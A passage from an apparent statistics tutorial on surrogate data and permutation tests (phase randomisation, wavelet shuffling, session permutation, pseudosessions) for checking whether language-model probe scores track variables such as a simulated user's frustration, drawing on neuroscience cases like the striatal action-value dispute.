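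Language-model data often have such fixed landmarks, including instructions at the start and a final answer at the end. Smooth changes can also cause trouble if both series rise quickly over the first few hundred tokens and then level off. A shift test can then give a positive result because both series depend on position, and this result can be mistaken for a link between the unit and the target variable.

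Researchers often use the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to check whether a single series is stationary, but Yuan and Shou note that the test rules out only some kinds of nonstationarity, such as a random walk. A series can pass even if its properties change over time in other ways.

If the only problem is a fixed trend, Yuan and Shou suggest removing the trend, shifting what remains, and then adding the unshifted trend back to each shifted series. With many conversations, a researcher could estimate the trend by averaging the ratings at each turn. This method doesn't help if the spread of the values or their autocorrelation also changes with position.

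Sometimes the researcher can make the target variable stationary by design. For a property of the text, such as its topic, the researcher can give the model excerpts that start at random points in much longer documents. The topic then has nearly the same distribution at every position in an excerpt, so the researcher can shift it even though the model's activity still depends on position. A significant result would show that the activity and the topic are related, but that relation could still come from something else that varies with topic, such as sentence length.

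## Surrogate series that keep the autocorrelation

A time-shift test can use only the false alignments that the data contain, and a 200-turn conversation contains few. Researchers can make as many surrogates as they like by generating new series with the same autocorrelation as the real one. Physicists developed most of these methods to test claims that an irregular signal was chaotic, by checking whether random noise with the same autocorrelation would look just as irregular. To test the frustration probe, a researcher generates surrogate ratings, correlates each set with the real scores, and computes the p-value as for shuffles.

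### Fourier phase randomisation

Any series of 200 ratings is a constant plus a sum of waves that complete 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 cycles over the conversation. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. *Phase randomisation* keeps the amplitudes and moves the peaks at random. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, describe the algorithm:

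1. Subtract the mean from the ratings and take their Fourier transform,
$$Y_k = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} y_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/n} = A_k e^{i\phi_k},$$
where $A_k$ is the amplitude and $\phi_k$ the phase of the wave with $k$ cycles.
2. Add an independent random angle $\varphi_k$ between 0 and $2\pi$ to each phase.
3. Give $Y_{n-k}$ the opposite angle, $-\varphi_k$, so that the surrogate consists of real numbers. If $n$ is even, the fastest wave gets a random sign instead.
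4. Reverse the Fourier transform to get the surrogate ratings.

The *power spectrum* is the list of squared amplitudes $A_k^2$, which the algorithm never changes. The spectrum in turn fixes the circular autocorrelation, which treats the series as a loop and pairs the last ratings with the first. With the ratings scaled to variance 1,

$$C_y(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} y_t\, y_{(t+\tau) \bmod n} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k A_k^2\, e^{2\pi i k\tau/n}.$$

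Every surrogate has the same circular autocorrelation as the real ratings because computing the autocorrelation multiplies each wave by a copy of itself, which cancels the phases.

By the same algebra, the null distribution of correlations between the real scores and the surrogate ratings has mean zero and variance $\frac{1}{n}\sum_\tau C_x(\tau)\,C_y(\tau)$. This is the variance formula behind the effective sample size, with circular autocorrelations measured from the data. For a plain correlation, phase randomisation is therefore another way to correct the sample size, and autocorrelation is just as hard to estimate from a short series. But phase randomisation also works for statistics that have no variance formula, such as the error of a decoder.

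The null hypothesis is that the ratings are independent of the scores and come from a stationary, linear, Gaussian process, meaning a steady stream of normally distributed shocks passed through a fixed filter. The mean and autocorrelation describe such a process completely, so randomising the phases discards no information about it. It does discard information about any other process. *NeuMapper*, a paper on brain dynamics, notes that data may differ from their phase-randomised versions because they are non-stationary, nonlinear, non-Gaussian or any combination of these. Likewise, the probe could have a small p-value because the ratings do not fit the assumed process, even if they are unrelated to the scores.

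### When the ends do not match

Treating the series as a loop is a problem when it ends far from where it began. If frustration climbs in a straight line, about 61% of its power is in the wave that completes one cycle over the conversation. A typical surrogate is then a single hump or dip, with some jaggedness, that ends near its starting value. An unrelated score that also climbs in a straight line correlates more strongly with the real series than with any surrogate, so it gets the smallest possible p-value, as it does with circular shifts.

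Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, measure the mismatch as a share of the series' total variation:

$$\gamma = \frac{(y_1 - y_n)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}.$$

In a smooth simulated series of 1,500 values, a mismatch of only 0.45% between the two ends made the surrogates visibly more jagged than the original. The jump from the last value back to the first contains fast waves whose phases line up at the jump, and randomising the phases spreads those waves over the whole surrogate. Schreiber and Schmitz removed the problem by keeping a stretch of 1,350 values whose ends almost matched. For a straight climb over 200 turns, the mismatch $\gamma$ is about 5.9%, and no stretch of the climb has matching ends. Schreiber and Schmitz knew of only one method that preserves the ordinary autocorrelation instead of the circular one, and it needs a lot of computing time.

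### Keeping the original values

Phase-randomised ratings follow a bell curve, so they can fall below 0 or above 10. To avoid this, the *amplitude-adjusted* method starts with 200 normally distributed random numbers, arranged in the same rank order as the ratings, so that the smallest number is at the turn with the lowest rating. The researcher randomises the phases of this series, then puts the original ratings into the rank order of the result. The surrogate is a reordering of the real ratings, like a shuffle, but it still changes slowly.

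The null hypothesis now also allows a stationary, linear, Gaussian process to be observed through a fixed, invertible distortion. Schreiber and Schmitz show how much this covers by cubing the values of a first-order autoregressive series. The cubed series is mostly quiet with occasional large bursts, and a surrogate with the same values and autocorrelation has similar bursts.

Rank order is ambiguous when many values are equal. Such ties are common because neurons often fire no spikes on a trial, and most sparse-autoencoder features are zero at most tokens. If a program breaks ties by position, a long run of zeros gets steadily rising ranks. Shin and colleagues replaced the zeros in their spike counts with small random values before ranking them, which prevents this false trend but adds fast noise.

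The method also makes surrogates change too quickly when a series is short and strongly autocorrelated. Matching ranks to a finite set of random numbers introduces small errors that are uncorrelated over time, which act like added white noise. Schreiber and Schmitz found a clear discrepancy even with 4,096 measurements of a sleeping patient's breathing. In a test of the frustration probe, such surrogates would match the slow scores too rarely, producing false positives.

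An iterative version from *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* reduces this error while keeping the same null hypothesis. It starts from a shuffle of the ratings and alternates between two corrections. The first replaces the Fourier amplitudes of the current series with those of the real ratings and keeps its phases. The second rearranges the real ratings to follow the rank order of the resulting series. After a finite number of rounds, the order stops changing. The final series matches either the values or the spectrum of the real ratings exactly, depending on which correction comes last, and has a small error in the other. The method still has the problem with mismatched ends, because it matches the spectrum of the ratings joined into a loop.

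### Wavelet shuffling

A *wavelet transform* describes a series as a sum of short wiggles, each with a location and a scale. *Wavelet shuffling* permutes the sizes of the wiggles within each scale and then reverses the transform. The null hypothesis is that the series is independent of the one it is compared with and that the wiggles at each scale are exchangeable, so large ones are equally likely at any time. This null hypothesis allows sudden changes at random times, which phase randomisation would spread across the whole series.

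*A wavelet-based estimator of the degrees of freedom*, a brain-imaging paper, notes that wavelet resampling may give fewer false positives than Fourier resampling. Harris found the same with simulated neurons, but wavelet shuffling still gave substantially more false positives than linear shifts. This is probably partly because very few wavelet coefficients capture the slow change. Each scale has half as many coefficients as the next finer one, so a series of 200 trials has about 100 at the finest scale but only six and three at the two coarsest scales usually available.

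Another wavelet method, from *Detecting dynamic spatial correlation patterns with generalized wavelet coherence*, does not assume stationarity. It keeps the strength of every frequency at every moment, takes the phases from white noise, and then rescales the result to the original values. A surrogate can therefore fluctuate weakly early in the series and strongly later, as the original did. The null hypothesis is that only the timing within these fluctuations is random.

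### Simulating from a fitted model

A researcher can also generate surrogate ratings from an autoregressive model fitted to the real ones. *The backbone network of dynamic functional connectivity* describes the procedure for brain scans. The model predicts each value from the previous $p$ values. The researcher starts it with $p$ successive values from the real data and applies it repeatedly, adding fresh Gaussian noise at each step, until the surrogate is long enough. The null hypothesis is that the ratings come from this fitted model and are independent of the scores. If the model's errors are not Gaussian, the researcher can shuffle them and use them as the noise, as in *System identification and surrogate data analyses imply approximate Gaussianity and non-stationarity*. That paper also shuffles the errors in blocks, which keeps short runs of similar errors together.

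These surrogates can end far from where they began, so they avoid the false loop. Their autocorrelation also varies from one surrogate to the next, as it would across real repeats of a conversation, whereas phase-randomised surrogates all share one spectrum.

Estimates of autocorrelation from a short series tend to be too low, which makes the fitted model less reliable. If the scores and the ratings both have a true lag-one autocorrelation of 0.97 and the researcher simulates ratings at 0.95, the variance formula gives a null distribution about 14% too narrow. The model may also be the wrong kind for the data. It turns a series of rare steps into constant small drifts, and shuffling the model's errors breaks up the runs of errors that made each step.

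### Many units at once

When a decoder predicts frustration from several units, or a researcher takes the largest correlation over thousands of features, the surrogates have to keep the correlations between those units or features. Giving each feature its own random phases would make near-duplicate features unrelated, so the largest chance correlation would be too high and the test would miss real links.

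Prichard and Theiler solve this by adding the same random angle $\varphi_k$ to every unit at frequency $k$. The relation between units $j$ and $l$ at that frequency depends on the product

$$X_{j,k}^{*}\,X_{l,k} = A_{j,k}\,A_{l,k}\,e^{i(\phi_{l,k}-\phi_{j,k})},$$

where the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. Only the difference between the two phases appears, so a common angle cancels. All correlations between the units survive, at every lag around the loop. The ratings must not get the same angles, or their link with the units would survive too.

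With a single target variable, it is simpler to randomise that variable and leave the units unchanged. For correlations and linear regressions, this gives the same null distribution as randomising all the units with common phases, because rotating the phases of one side forwards is equivalent to rotating those of the other side backwards. Only one side therefore has to fit the null hypothesis, whether or not it is the side the researcher randomises.

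### Why two simulations disagreed

Harris found that phase randomisation gave many more false positives than linear shifts, and listed it among the methods with false positive rates of up to 100%. Shin and colleagues tested both phase randomisation and the amplitude-adjusted method, with 1,000 surrogates for each simulated neuron, and found a false positive rate of about 5%, no more than expected by chance.

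Most of the difference comes from how the neurons were simulated. Harris's neurons took about two smooth steps per session, added to noise that was correlated over 5,000 trials, in sessions of only 200 trials. A neuron that steps up once is far more active at the end of the session than at the start, though its activity hardly changes from one trial to the next. Harris attributes the false positives to the loop. Surrogate activity always ends close to where it began and has extra fast variation, so it predicts the behaviour less well than the real activity does, even when the real activity and the behaviour are unrelated.

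Shin and colleagues' first-order firing rates had a much shorter memory, and the spike counts generated from them were noisier still. The real neurons they were meant to resemble had an average trial-to-trial autocorrelation of only about 0.19. With so little autocorrelation, neighbouring counts differ almost as much as the first and last counts do, so joining the ends creates no unusual jump. Apart from the randomness of the spike counts, the simulated neurons came from the kind of process the method assumes. The action values they were compared with came from real behaviour and changed in blocks, but this did little harm because the simulated neurons fitted the null hypothesis.

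The two results are compatible, because Shin and colleagues showed that the method works when a unit's memory is short and its fluctuations are linear, while Harris showed that it can fail badly with steps and session-long drifts. Harris's simulations are the better guide for a frustration score that climbs through a conversation. Shin and colleagues advise researchers to check each method on simulated data that share the important features of the real data. Here those features include the slow drift and the size of the mismatch between the start and end of the series.

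### Surrogates for language-model activity

Lubana and colleagues measured how far language-model activity departs from these assumptions, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary text. The pattern of cosine similarity between hidden states 5 to 20 tokens apart changed with position in the text. The hidden states of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional hidden states, but the activity is still clearly autocorrelated and nonstationary.

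Lubana and colleagues compared the real activity with two artificial versions. The first permutes the positions within each text at random, which keeps every hidden state but gives all positions the same distribution. The number of dimensions in use grew with position in the real activity but stayed nearly constant in the permuted version. This comparison is fair because they measured the number of dimensions across many texts at one position at a time, so autocorrelation within a text does not affect the count. The permuted version would be a poor null model for a claim that a unit tracks a variable, because it destroys autocorrelation, as shuffling single turns does.

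The second version starts from a table of the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the hidden states at positions $i$ and $j$. It replaces each entry with the average for all pairs of positions the same distance apart:

$$\tilde{S}_{ij} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{t=1}^{T-k} S_{t,\,t+k}, \qquad k = |i-j|,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. The new table shows what the similarities would look like if they depended only on distance. Any systematic difference from the real table is evidence that autocorrelation changes with position. But the method produces a table of similarities, with no surrogate hidden states that a researcher could feed to a probe or correlate with ratings. It also produces only one table, so it cannot give a p-value.

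Surrogates can also test claims about text itself. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) turned texts into sequences of token embeddings and studied how certain directions of meaning occur in bursts. Neither randomly permuted tokens nor a surrogate with matched long-range memory reproduced the burstiness, and the paper concludes that the order in which a text moves through meanings is essential to the effect. However, the second surrogate matched long-range memory only through a single exponent, which describes how fluctuations grow with timescale. Sequences with the same exponent can still differ in their short-range autocorrelation, so the comparison does not rule out ordinary autocorrelation as the cause.

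### Four null distributions for the same recordings

Geirnaert and colleagues compared shuffling with three other methods on recordings of brain responses to speech, and found that shuffling gave by far the narrowest null distribution. The recordings came from 121 participants, each wearing 64 electrodes, who listened to an 876-second story. A linear decoder reconstructed eight features of the speech, including loudness and word onsets, and the researchers correlated each reconstruction with the real feature in short windows. They compared the methods for loudness in five-second windows. The other three methods were circular shifts, phase randomisation and *misalignment*, which pairs a reconstruction with real speech from another part of the story.

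Circular shifts produced a null distribution with a mean above zero and a second peak at high correlations, because small shifts left the speech nearly aligned with the original. Loudness stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so 100 independent shifts would need a window of at least 4.25 minutes. Phase randomisation had no such limit and produced a broad, smooth distribution, but it removed the sharp onsets of natural speech and gave every surrogate the same spectrum.

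Geirnaert and colleagues recommend misalignment. Each surrogate is real speech with its own onsets and spectrum, so the null distribution includes the natural variation between stretches of speech. The test then shows whether the brain response matches the speech the person heard more closely than it matches other speech of the same kind. They support this recommendation by argument only, since the true null distribution for these recordings is unknown and the study did not measure false positive rates on data with no link between speech and brain response. The only check they require of any method is that the null correlations average zero.

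They also show how to set a significance threshold with few surrogates. They convert each null correlation to $z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r)$, estimate the variance of $z$ around zero, and take the threshold from a normal distribution. With 100 misaligned pairs, the false positive rate was on average within one percentage point of the intended 5%. This measures how well the shortcut reproduces a much larger set of misaligned pairs, not whether misalignment is the right null model.

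The size of a correlation was a poor guide to its significance. Loudness filtered to a narrow band, 1 to 1.1 cycles per second, gave some of the highest correlations of any feature, even though it carries almost no information about the speech. Compared with its own null distribution, it was significant in far fewer windows than the other features. A heavily smoothed probe score could also produce a high correlation by chance.

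Misalignment assumes that the speech and its relation to the brain response are roughly stationary over the recording. It also requires the substituted segment to be far enough from the original that the two are no longer correlated. The frustration ratings meet neither condition. They tend to rise with turn number, and an autocorrelation of 0.95 takes about 60 turns to fade, which leaves little of a 200-turn conversation to use. The unrelated ratings would have to come from other conversations.

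## Exchanging whole sequences or regenerating the target variable

Ratings from another conversation make realistic surrogates. They start low if users usually start calm, climb if frustration usually climbs, and reflect any event that happens at turn 100 in every conversation. Harris recommends a test based on such exchanges, called *session permutation*, for variables the experimenter does not control. When the experimenter does control the variable, Harris prefers to generate new histories with the same random procedure that produced the real one.

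### Session permutation

Suppose there are $n$ conversations, and write $\mathbf{x}_s$ and $\mathbf{y}_s$ for the score and rating histories of conversation $s$. The researcher adds up an association measure $V$, such as the correlation, over the true pairs, then does the same after exchanging the rating histories according to a permutation $\pi$:

$$V_{\text{true}} = \sum_{s=1}^{n} V(\mathbf{x}_s, \mathbf{y}_s), \qquad V_\pi = \sum_{s=1}^{n} V(\mathbf{x}_s, \mathbf{y}_{\pi(s)}).$$

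The p-value is the share of all $n!$ permutations, including the true pairing, whose total is at least $V_{\text{true}}$. The permutations don't reorder turns within a conversation.

The test is valid if either the rating histories or the score histories are exchangeable between conversations. Each history can drift, jump or change its variance with position. A crash scripted for turn 100 can invalidate a shift test, but this test remains valid because the ratings and scores jump at that turn in every mismatched pair too. In Harris's simulations, session permutation gave evenly spread p-values when there was no link, as a valid test should, and very small ones when there was.

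The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of sequences. The last column of the table is for a variant of the test described below.

| Sequences | Permutations | Smallest p-value, session permutation | Smallest p-value, permute-match test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |

Harris advises using at least five sessions. Four can just reach the 5% level, but only if the true pairing beats all 23 others.

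The totals take little compute to calculate, because each is a sum of entries from one table of $n^2$ associations. Crosse, Zuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* that ten trials allow at most 100 pairings of a brain response with a stimulus, so drawing 1,000 random pairings would only repeat them. Session permutation combines the same 100 values into millions of totals, but the evidence still comes from ten sequences.

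Harris notes that the test still works when each session records different neurons, but it can then only show that the recorded population as a whole is related to behaviour. In a language model, the units stay the same, so a researcher can test each one. To search 16,384 features, the researcher applies the same permutations to all of them and keeps the largest total for each permutation, as with shuffles.

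### Three or four sequences

Yuan developed the *permute-match test* for experiments with very few replicates. It first checks for a *perfect match*, in which every rating history correlates more strongly with the scores from its own conversation than with those from any other.

To see how unlikely this is by chance, hold the $n$ score histories fixed and suppose that the ratings are unrelated to them. Let $q_j$ be the probability that a rating history correlates best with score history $j$. If the rating histories are independent draws from one distribution, these probabilities are the same for all of them and add up to at most 1. A perfect match requires history 1 to go with 1, history 2 with 2, and so on, so

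$$P(\text{perfect match}) \le q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n \le \frac{1}{n^n}.$$

The last step holds because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. The researcher can therefore report $p = 1/n^n$ after a perfect match. If there is none, they check the other direction and report $2/n^n if every score history correlates best with its own ratings. If that fails too, they use the ordinary session permutation p-value. This p-value needs no further correction, because a perfect match in either direction guarantees that the true pairing has the highest total.

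Yuan applied the test to three ten-minute videos of groups of ten zebrafish to ask whether the fish swim faster when they are more closely aligned. Speed appeared to fall over time in all three videos, and even the mismatched pairs correlated positively. But each video's speed correlated most strongly with its own alignment, which gave $p = 1/27$, or about 0.04. The result stayed significant when Yuan cut the videos to lengths between 20 seconds and ten minutes. Because these shorter versions overlap, they show that the result is stable but add little evidence.

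The permute-match test requires independent sequences, which is a slightly stricter condition than exchangeability. The researcher must also decide, before seeing the data, which direction to check first. In language-model research, the test is most useful when each sequence takes a long time to produce, such as an agent's attempt at a task that lasts days.

### Forty conversations

More sequences are usually easy to get. Martorell and Bianchi produced their 800 conversations by using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the user. Human raters cost more, but suppose our researcher can afford ratings for 40 conversations of 200 turns, each with a different user.

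Within conversations, the frustration scores and ratings correlate at 0.60 on average. The researcher computes all 1,600 correlations between a score history and a rating history, then samples 9,999 of the $40!$ ways to pair the histories. Mismatched pairs correlate at 0.45 on average, because both series usually climb. If the correlations of individual mismatched pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average over 40 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The real average is then about three standard deviations above the mean of the permuted averages, and the p-value is about 0.001.

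Testing whether the 40 correlations average more than zero would have given a far smaller p-value, but most of that average comes from the shared climb. Only the excess of 0.15 depends on using the ratings from the right conversation.

### Common trends and differences between conversations

Session permutation can miss real tracking when all conversations follow a similar course. Suppose the probe reproduces the ratings exactly, but 90% of the variance in each rating history comes from a rise that is the same in every conversation. Mismatched pairs then correlate at about 0.9 and true pairs at 1, so only the remaining 10% of the variance distinguishes them. If every conversation followed exactly the same course, all permutations would give the same test statistic and the p-value would be 1.

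Subtracting the average rating at each turn, taken over all 40 conversations, makes the remaining differences easier to see. The test stays valid because this average treats all conversations alike. But subtraction cannot recover the lost evidence. With covariance as the association measure, it does not change the p-value, because a common trend adds the same amount to every permutation's total. Subtraction helps more with the permute-match test, where a score history that by chance climbs unusually smoothly can be the best match for the ratings in every conversation and prevent a perfect match.

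The test can also detect a real association that is little evidence that the probe tracks the rated variable. If the hard part of the installation comes early for some users and late for others, even a probe that responds only to error messages will produce scores that match the ratings from the same conversation best. The scores and ratings really are dependent, so the test is correct to detect this. Harris gives the example of animals that use different strategies and also have different numbers of recorded neurons. Collecting more conversations makes such a result more significant.

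Exchanging ratings only between similar conversations reduces this problem. For example, a researcher could exchange them among conversations in which users install the same program on the same operating system, or among conversations with the same person. The choice of groups determines which explanations the test excludes, and another factor that varies within a group can still produce a positive result.

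### Unequal lengths and shared prompts

Real conversations differ in length, and cutting each mismatched pair to the length of its shorter member can produce false positives. In the earlier example, a score and a rating both climb steadily with independent noise. They correlate at about 0.87 over 200 turns but only 0.62 over 100 turns, because the climb is smaller relative to the noise. If 20 conversations have 100 turns and 20 have 200, the true pairs average 0.74. Mismatched pairs average 0.68, because most of them include a short conversation. These averages vary so little that the test would almost always give a false positive.

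The simplest remedy is to use the first 100 turns of every conversation. To keep the later turns, the researcher can instead exchange ratings only between conversations of the same length. Conversations of different lengths may still differ in other ways, for example if angry users give up sooner.

Prompts can make conversations depend on each other. Martorell and Bianchi used the same 100 topics for all eight models and chose some topics to elicit particular emotional states. Their 800 conversations are therefore not independent, and they resampled topics to compute some of their confidence intervals. For session permutation, a researcher could draw one permutation of the 100 topics and apply it to all eight models.

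If several conversations start from the same prompt, the researcher can also exchange ratings only among those conversations. This tests for a link beyond what the prompt determines. With ten prompts and four conversations for each, there are $(4!)^{10}$ permutations, or about 63 trillion. However, if the prompt scripts all of the user's messages, the ratings of those messages are identical in every conversation from that prompt, so exchanging them has no effect.

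### Pseudosessions

In a *pseudosession*, the researcher keeps the real activity and replaces the target variable with a new history drawn from the process that generated the original. This works only if the experimenter generated the variable at random by a known rule. Harris's block variable qualifies because a computer can draw new block lengths as often as needed. The researcher refits any decoder to each new history and ranks the real association among those obtained from the new histories.

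The test is valid because, if the activity is unrelated to the target, the real and regenerated histories are interchangeable. They are independent draws from the same distribution, and the activity carries no information about which one the experiment used. This requires no assumptions about the activity, so one session can be enough. The target doesn't have to be stationary either, because each regenerated history has the same dependence on trial number as the original.

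Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed a similar test for a hedge fund that had randomly assigned trading orders to human traders or computer algorithms for a year. Applied to frustration, their null hypothesis is that the score at every turn would have been the same under any schedule of moods:

$$x_t(w) = x_t(w') \quad \text{for all schedules } w, w' \text{ and all turns } t.$$

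If the schedule does not affect the scores, any other schedule would have produced the same scores. The researcher can therefore compute the statistic for each possible schedule without a model of the scores. Rejecting the hypothesis means that the schedule affected the scores. A shared driver cannot explain the result, because only the random draw determined the schedule.

Clinical researchers use the same logic to test a treatment on a single patient. *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*, on speech therapy for autistic children, describes drawing the treatment schedule at random from a list of permissible schedules and recomputing the statistic for every schedule on the list. If treatment must follow one unbroken baseline period, the list is short and the p-value cannot be very small. *Power of a randomization test* reports a long disagreement over whether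 autocorrelated measurements invalidate these tests. The tests are valid if the schedule was chosen at random and the surrogates follow the same rule, because the proof makes no assumption about the measurements. Autocorrelation can still make an effect harder to detect.

### Three null models for one experiment

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, needed different null models for different variables in the same experiment. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. On each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. After 90 trials with equal odds, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switched.

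For the side of the pattern, they used pseudosessions. They reran the program that had generated the trials, usually 200 times, and repeated the whole decoding analysis on each new sequence.

The mouse's choices were not under the experimenters' control, so they built *synthetic sessions* from a model of its behaviour. In the model, the mouse's expectation $\pi_t$ that the next pattern will appear on the right is a running average of its past choices:

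$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}[\text{the mouse chose right on trial } t].$$

They fitted the learning rate $\alpha$ to each session, generated new patterns, and let the model choose. The same simulations supplied sequences of rewards.

They had no adequate model of wheel speed, so they used *imposter sessions*. To make each one, they joined the trials from all other sessions end to end and took a random run of consecutive trials as long as the session they were testing.

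Only the pseudosessions are fully protected by randomisation. The validity of synthetic sessions depends on how accurately the model reproduces the animal's behaviour. If a tired mouse gradually starts to favour one side and the model does not reproduce this, the synthetic choices will change too quickly and the null distribution will be too narrow. Even a perfect model would not distinguish neurons that track choice from neurons that respond to the pattern. The mice chose correctly on 81% of trials, so neurons that respond only to the pattern also predict the real choices, but not synthetic choices made in response to different patterns. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that their decoding analysis does not separate such related variables, and they used other analyses that do.

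Imposter sessions solve the problem of unequal lengths, but they can start midway through one session and run into the next. The mice reacted more slowly towards the end of a session, and an imposter session would usually put that slowing at the wrong time. Neural activity that drifts with time on task could then match the real wheel movements better than it matches the imposter movements.

A researcher studying a language model seldom needs a behavioural model like the one for the mice, because running the language model again from the same starting point in a new conversation produces another history from the real process.

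### Randomising a simulated user's mood

Experimenters can randomly assign a simulated user's mood, which they cannot do with a real user. *TurnFlow* (2026) describes a simulator in which a written scenario can set the user's stance at each turn, such as accepting or resisting a suggestion, while a language model chooses the words. In the project's tests, a simulator that did not separate stance from wording could drift from the scenario.

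Pseudosessions require a random schedule. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) uses a simulated user whose anger rises by a fixed rule. For example, the user expresses more blame, disdain or frustration between 40% and 60% of the way through each conversation. This suits a stress test, but it makes mood depend entirely on turn number. Running the rule again would give the same schedule, so it can't produce pseudosessions.

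For the frustration probe, a program could instead divide each 200-turn conversation into ten blocks of 20 turns and randomly choose five in which the user is frustrated, which gives 252 possible schedules. The researcher correlates the probe's scores with the schedule used, then redraws the schedule and correlates the same scores with the new one.

If the scores have an autocorrelation of 0.95 and no link to mood, these correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.27. A correlation of 0.5 in a single conversation would have a p-value of about 0.07. With 40 conversations, each with its own schedule, the researcher redraws all 40 schedules for every surrogate and compares the real average correlation with the surrogate averages. The surrogate averages have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an average correlation of 0.2 would be clear evidence of an effect. Shorter blocks would give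 more independent comparisons, but a user whose mood changes every few turns is less realistic, and the probe's score may take several turns to respond.

The target variable in this test is the scheduled mood. Human ratings of the messages can confirm that the simulator followed its instructions, but the researcher cannot redraw them because they are results of the experiment.

A significant result shows that the mood instructions changed the probe's score. The effect could still come from swear words, shorter messages or the assistant's apologies. The program can randomise some of these separately, for example by making half of the frustrated messages polite. The frustration is also a language model's imitation, which may differ from how real users write.

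### When the target depends on the model's output

Outside such experiments, a user's mood depends partly on what the assistant says. A unit might be active when the assistant is about to give an unhelpful answer, and the answer then annoys the user. Session permutation can detect the dependence between the unit's activity and the user's mood but does not show its direction.

Some simulators include the same feedback. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user has scores for anger and trust, and a language model usually raises or lowers each by up to 8 points after reading the assistant's reply. Drawing new anger histories independently of the replies would give the wrong null distribution.

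If a known rule determines how the replies affect mood, the researcher can sometimes account for that effect. Suppose a program makes the user frustrated with probability 0.7 after an unhelpful reply and 0.3 after a helpful one. The researcher can keep the recorded replies and scores and draw new moods with those probabilities. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, describe when this gives an exact test. Here the null hypothesis would have to be that mood affects neither the scores nor the replies, but it is rarely plausible that mood has no effect on the replies. They also extend the approach to some more complicated cases by weighting surrogates differently, but the researcher still needs to know the probability of each assignment.

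Labels assigned after a conversation cause a related problem. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) consider a user labelled "easily frustrated" in the records of an unhelpful assistant. The label may describe the assistant's answers more than the user. The paper recommends fixing traits such as initial mood and patience before the conversation begins, and letting frustration develop in response to the replies.

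An interpretability researcher could randomly assign high or low patience to each of the 40 simulated users, then reassign the labels many times to get a null distribution. This preserves a realistic exchange between user and assistant, and the random assignment still supports a causal conclusion. But each conversation provides only one random assignment instead of a schedule of ten blocks, and the result shows the total effect of patience on the probe's score, including any effect through the assistant's own replies.

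## The dispute over action-value neurons in the striatum

The best-documented case of better null models changing a finding concerns the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps animals learn from reward. By 2018, several laboratories had reported that 12–40% of its neurons track action values, the expected reward for each available action. The neurons' firing rates drift slowly, and action values also change slowly because they are calculated from rewards over many trials.

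In the usual model, the animal keeps a running estimate for each action. After it chooses action $i$ on trial $t$ and receives a reward $R(t)$ of 0 or 1, the estimate becomes

$$Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + \alpha\,\big(R(t) - Q_i(t)\big),$$

while the value of the other action stays the same. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, one reward raises a value of 0.5 to only 0.55. The animal has to choose an action about seven times before its value moves halfway to a new level, and an action that the animal avoids keeps its old value. Action values therefore change over tens of trials.

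Nobody can observe these values directly. Researchers find the learning rate that best predicts the animal's choices, compute the values from it, and regress each neuron's spike count $s(t)$ on the values of both actions:

$$s(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Q_1(t) + \beta_2 Q_2(t) + \text{error}.$$

The standard analysis labels a neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ is significant. At the 5% level, 9.5% of neurons unrelated to action value should pass by chance.

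### Value neurons in unrelated data

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that chose between two actions in four blocks of trials, each with its own reward probabilities. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed one of the action values, and 20,000 whose rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. The standard analysis labelled 42% of each group as action-value neurons, so the label was no evidence that a neuron tracked an action value.

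The strength of the relationship was also a poor guide to which neurons represented value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that action values explained more variance in the random-walk neurons than in the true value neurons.

Real neural activity is not a random walk, so the researchers also paired simulated action values with recordings from unrelated experiments. The standard analysis labelled 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons. It did the same for 23% of recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were hearing tones and had no actions to choose between. Both figures are within the range that laboratories had reported for the striatum.

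Several laboratories had already tried to deal with slow drift. One method was to repeat each block and discard any neuron whose activity differed between the two identical blocks. With this method, 18% of random-walk neurons still passed as action-value neurons, when only 2% should have. Comparing 20 trials with 20 others misses many drifting neurons and so leaves them in the analysis.

Another method, *within-block permutation*, applies the within-block shuffle described earlier to spike counts. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that it still detected action values in random-walk neurons and in all three sets of real recordings that they paired with unrelated values. An action value may spend much of a 40-trial block rising or falling towards its new level, and a drifting neuron's activity can match that movement by chance. Shin and colleagues later confirmed the problem in their own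 simulations, where the method reduced false positives but their rate remained significantly above 5%.

### From 32% to 3.6%

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed testing each neuron by session permutation. A neuron passes only if its activity matches the action values from its own session unusually well compared with those from other sessions. About 10% of random-walk neurons passed, as expected by chance.

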